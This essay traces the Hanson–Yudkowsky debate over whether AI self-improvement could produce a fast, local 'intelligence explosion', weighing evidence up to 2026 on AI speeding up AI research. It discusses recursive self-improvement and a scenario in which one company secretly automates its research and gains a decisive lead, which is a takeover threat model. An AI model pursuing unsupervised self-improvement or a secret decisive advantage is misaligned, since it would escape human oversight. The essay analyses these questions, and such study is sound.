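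Cheap hardware doesn't by itself make a local takeoff more likely. It would let a small team work in secret, but it would also let many other teams try. If AI needs enormous computers, fewer organizations can compete, but each is harder to hide.

### The book and Yudkowsky's report

MIRI, called the Singularity Institute at the time of the debate, published the collected argument in 2013 as a free ebook. It is about 730 pages long, according to the mathematician Haggstrom (2013). Its 62 chapters reprint the 2008 posts along with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller, and many end with comments by Hanson and Yudkowsky. A postscript adds the Jane Street transcript, Hanson's later posts and a summary by Kaj Sotala. It also has two posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that people should arrange to be frozen when they die.

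The last and longest chapter, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), is new work that rebuilds Yudkowsky's side of the argument around the returns on cognitive reinvestment. In his post introducing it, he called it a more compact and "hopefully more coherent" successor to the debate. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) presents the 93-page report as a statement of an open problem. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns, so that people could check which curves were already inconsistent with history.

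He described three possibilities, using k, a term from the reactor comparison, for the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, if an effort of w returns only log(w), which the AI adds to its next effort, then starting with a w of 1,000 returns 6.908 in the first round and 6.915 in the second, and the return hardly changes after that. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and the economy grows at a steady but faster rate, roughly as Hanson expected. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can also reinvest its gains quickly.

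The last condition fills a gap in the 2008 equations, which had no unit of time. Building a chip factory takes years, but an AI can rewrite its software or rent more servers much faster. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff therefore needs large gains from the faster kinds of investment. He no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much, because an AI would look for better algorithms and more of the existing computers before waiting for new chips.

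Yudkowsky's most original evidence is the size of the human brain, which grew to about four times that of a chimpanzee's even though it uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and further thinking were worth little, natural selection should have kept the saving. Brains would then have shrunk as their algorithms improved. Since they grew, Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made each additional bit of brain more valuable. He also noted that a fourfold increase had been enough for human intelligence, so large gains in ability don't always require exponentially more hardware.

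Language and a growing stock of shared skills could also explain the same growth, because a bigger brain would be a net advantage if its owner had more to learn. That is close to Hanson's account of why humans outcompeted other species. Yudkowsky considered a similar objection, that the step from chimpanzees to humans may have been a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate knowledge. He replied that humans may be only slightly past that threshold and that others probably lie ahead. He conceded that growth records make such claims hard to confirm or refute.

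Yudkowsky also argued that adding people is a poor way to add intelligence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote with advice from strong players. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky concluded that one larger or better-designed mind would usually be worth more than many more ordinary ones, and that Hanson's economy of copied human minds left out the most important gains. But civilizations combine people's abilities better than a vote on each chess move does, because firms and markets get most of their advantage from dividing work among specialists.

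Yudkowsky acknowledged that his evidence suggested a direction but didn't give him numbers, and he thought he knew relatively little about the returns on larger brains or more hardware. He thought an AI might take anywhere from seconds to years to reach superintelligence, a much wider range than the "weeks or hours" of 2008. He was also unsure how capable an AI would have to be to start the process, and how much slow experiments and machinery would hold back a fast-thinking AI.

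### The economists' side

The economist Bryan Caplan read the book and wrote on Econlib (2013) that he doubted superintelligence would come, but that if it did, it would come gradually and in many places, as Hanson thought. He argued that very intelligent people don't get more intelligent over time, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. One of his readers pointed out that such people have no effective way to change how their brains work, while an AI with access to its own code would have one. Yudkowsky also accepted that growth would end somewhere, but he and Caplan disagreed about whether it would end near the human level or far above it.

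Hanson had restated his case that February, in *Foom Debate, Again*. Yudkowsky had accused him of treating the farming and industrial revolutions as the "one true analogy" for AI. Hanson denied this and said the past transitions gave only a weak starting estimate, to be adjusted for whatever was different about AI. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor in growth. But he said dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a takeoff, unless research on economic growth gave some special reason to expect it.

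Yudkowsky's report answers this well with an argument from economics itself. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and governments assumed they could use this relationship. In 1976 Robert Lucas explained why the relationship had broken down. Once the US Federal Reserve let inflation rise to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old pattern shifted. A trend is reliable only while the behavior that produces it stays the same. Growth models fitted to human innovators could fail in the same way.

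Like the Moore's Law argument of 2008, this weakens Hanson's forecast of speed more than his case against a local takeoff. The report also assumes a local takeoff at one important step. Yudkowsky expected an AI to spend most of its computing power on research and only a little on earning money to pay for it. He acknowledged the objection that other AIs would compete for the same paid work and drive down the AI's earnings, but replied that this wouldn't be a problem if one AI was already well ahead of the rest.

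## Later verdicts and the evidence up to December 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky kept arguing after the book came out, and in October 2017 they had a new example to argue about, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Google's AI lab DeepMind had given it only the rules and no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

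Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Go players had built up opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and DeepMind had discarded all of it and got a stronger player. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, the need for that kind of accumulated knowledge was supposed to stop any one AI from improving quickly, and the need for many components developed by other firms was supposed to stop any one lab from pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. Yudkowsky thought that if others couldn't copy it at once, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's unusual skill in using published ideas, or both.

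Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. His question was how complicated a strong and broad system has to be, and he thought one capable program built mainly around one simple tool was weak evidence about that. The human brain would be better evidence, as would broad artificial systems once people had built some. When Yudkowsky made a similar claim on Facebook about Go, Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that a small, secretive team can often improve one product a great deal, but that big jumps are rare and most of the value comes from many small improvements.

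Hanson's point about narrowness is fair. Go has fixed rules, players can see the whole board, and each game has a clear winner, so a program can generate as much useful experience as it needs. Few jobs are like that. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map, began by imitating human games.

Large language models, which learn by predicting text, are broad systems of the kind Hanson wanted to wait for. Their basic design is simple, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But they get their breadth by absorbing a large fraction of everything people have written, which is content in Hanson's sense.

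### A scorecard from 2023

In 2023 a pseudonymous LessWrong forum user went through the book and scored the predictions that later events had tested. The user asked whether the years since 2008 would have been more surprising to someone who had believed Hanson or to someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky won on Cyc, because the best AI systems do not rely on its hand-entered facts. He also won, by a smaller margin, on whether hand-coded AI would come before brain emulations, since both men had been very unsure of the dates. Hanson won on whether developers could transfer knowledge between AIs, whether they could transfer improved algorithms, and how much computing power AI would need.

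The author left three questions open: how much human content matters, whether simple designs work across many fields, and how many deep insights were still missing in 2008. On simple designs, Yudkowsky had since recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", but the author searched the book and couldn't find this argument. The author judged that Hanson did a little better overall, although a reader who weighted the questions differently could get anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. None of the five decided questions tests a takeoff directly.

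Several commenters disagreed with the author about sharing between AI systems. The author had pointed out that engineers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. One commenter replied that averaging works only if the two networks shared the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of language models. Another would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train new systems from scratch and reuse almost nothing. A third thought the author had read Hanson too generously. In this commenter's view, Hanson admired Cyc because he expected each skill to need its own engineering, which would mean that a single large network shouldn't have worked at all.

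The objections about sharing are good if the question is whether two finished AIs can exchange what they know. Separately trained networks still can't simply swap concepts, much as Yudkowsky expected. But developers can train one model on another's answers, which requires no common internal language, and hobbyists were already doing this with GPT-4 in 2023. People also carry algorithms between companies. Nearly all language models use the transformer, the kind of convergence Hanson had predicted, so an improvement to that network design helps anyone who learns of it.

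### Computing power

On the scorecard, Yudkowsky did worst on hardware. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a human-level mind. But deep learning took off in 2012, when the builders of the image-recognition network AlexNet used graphics chips to train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power developers used for training runs doubled about every six months.

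More recent evidence suggests a larger role for algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

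The ordinary processor in Yudkowsky's chess example, at 2.4 billion operations a second, would need more than a billion years to perform 10^26 operations. But Yudkowsky's guess was about running a mind, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A commenter on the scorecard made this point, noting that language models already ran on laptops. The author replied that models small enough for a laptop were much less capable, and that learning is a large part of intelligence.

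Yudkowsky was therefore badly wrong about how much hardware AI would need, but closer to right that algorithms would drive progress once the hardware existed. But these don't seem to be algorithms that a small team with little hardware would find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses techniques that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. A team with few chips might test such a technique and reasonably drop it.

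### How fast AI research is speeding up

The most direct evidence on speed comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews.

METR used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica's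 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to take that number largely on trust. The acceleration itself has some outside support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

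*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if overall progress is twice as fast, the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. For that product to grow twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, or about 3 times as fast if they supplied half.

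Finding better algorithms takes labor and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff report informally. On these figures, a tenfold gain in labor only doubles the rate of progress, the kind of diminishing return Hanson expected.

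Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. As Anthropic's researchers became faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training finished models. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute rose in proportion to the help from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. As a rough check, when both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The objection depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiment compute.

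Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If y is the total research done so far, then in the simplest case algorithmic efficiency is y^r. More efficient AIs do proportionally more research, so

dy/dt = y^r

This is the equation from the earlier table, with r in place of p, so growth explodes only if r is above 1.

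Davidson explains that companies probably overestimate r, because they test new algorithms on ever larger training runs, and computing power would barely grow during a rapid takeoff. In his hypothetical example, correcting for this reduces a year's efficiency gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. He considers an effect of this size minor, but it could still decide the outcome if r is close to 1. He asks AI companies to publish the data needed to find out.

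METR's figures can't settle this, because one year at a higher rate doesn't show whether the rate will keep rising. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar claim about full recursive self-improvement. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had modeled these questions, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

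AI development still involves people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but many of the gains reach the AI only when the company trains another model. Yudkowsky's 2008 account had no such delay. A doubled pace over a year is much slower than a jump in "weeks or hours", but it is much more feedback than EURISKO or Engelbart's team achieved.

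### Whether one project is pulling ahead

METR's findings about speed would fit an industry in which every company accelerates together. In December 2026, the AI industry looks much like the leaky one Hanson described. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have frontier models, and the best models with downloadable weights, which come from Chinese companies, are some months behind. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable one four months later. Companies also train models on their rivals' outputs.

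Anthropic resembles Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, except that it sells outsiders access to Claude. Hanson would have expected a company with such a valuable product to do this.

The evidence for locality is mostly in what companies hold back. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at the same pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their own AIs with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. A company's lead could therefore be larger than it appears from its public products.

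METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly such a lead might grow. METR found an acceleration of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. If the whole difference is real, Anthropic would gain half a year of progress at the old rate on the field each year. The field would need about four months to make that up at its new, faster pace. The true gap could be wider, because the 1.4 figure includes Anthropic's models. It could also be unreal, since METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Even if the gap is real, a lead that grows by four months a year is far smaller than the one Yudkowsky described.

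Anthropic's reason for the redactions, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", is also evidence about locality. The company evidently believes that it knows useful things its rivals don't, which supports Yudkowsky's view that organizations can keep secrets. It also believes that rivals could use those things if they read them in a report, which supports Hanson's view of how innovations spread.

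Companies might also choose to limit their leads. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their AIs well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own record and listed drawbacks of the measure. Leading companies that kept to such limits might stay close together even if none of their secrets leaked.

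The need for computing power makes a local takeoff by a small, unknown team less likely, since so much of the research depends on large experiments. A local takeoff could still happen at one of the few organizations that can afford them. A company that automated its research in secret and then obtained a large share of the world's chips would be in much the same position as the leading emulation project Shulman worried about in 2008.

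### Where Yudkowsky and Hanson stand

Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalized much faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. He attributes AI's heavy use of computing power to the limitations of researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. But he has also called for international law to ban very large clusters of AI chips. The scorecard questions whether that makes sense for someone who still thinks algorithms are the key, since a ban would push researchers to look for better ones. It could make sense if large clusters are the more immediate danger.

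He still expects a takeoff. He is most confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would lead to one, and less confident at lower levels. On this view, the modest feedback that METR measured in 2026 is weak evidence of what a much more capable AI would do.

Hanson titled his 2014 response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "I Still Don't Get Foom", and AlphaGo Zero didn't change his mind three years later. Language models have since become the kind of broad system he asked for. They support his emphasis on content and computing power, but they learn many skills with one general method, which is harder to reconcile with his praise for Cyc.

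The "brain in a box in a basement" could still appear if someone invents a different kind of AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model, so AI designs much more efficient than today's must be possible. If a small team found one, the world's data centers would already contain enough chips to run many copies of it. At Jane Street, Hanson conceded a similar case for brain emulations. The record of language models is weak evidence against this possibility, because it mostly shows how one kind of AI spreads. But the large AI companies are also looking for better designs, with far more researchers and computing power than a small team would have.
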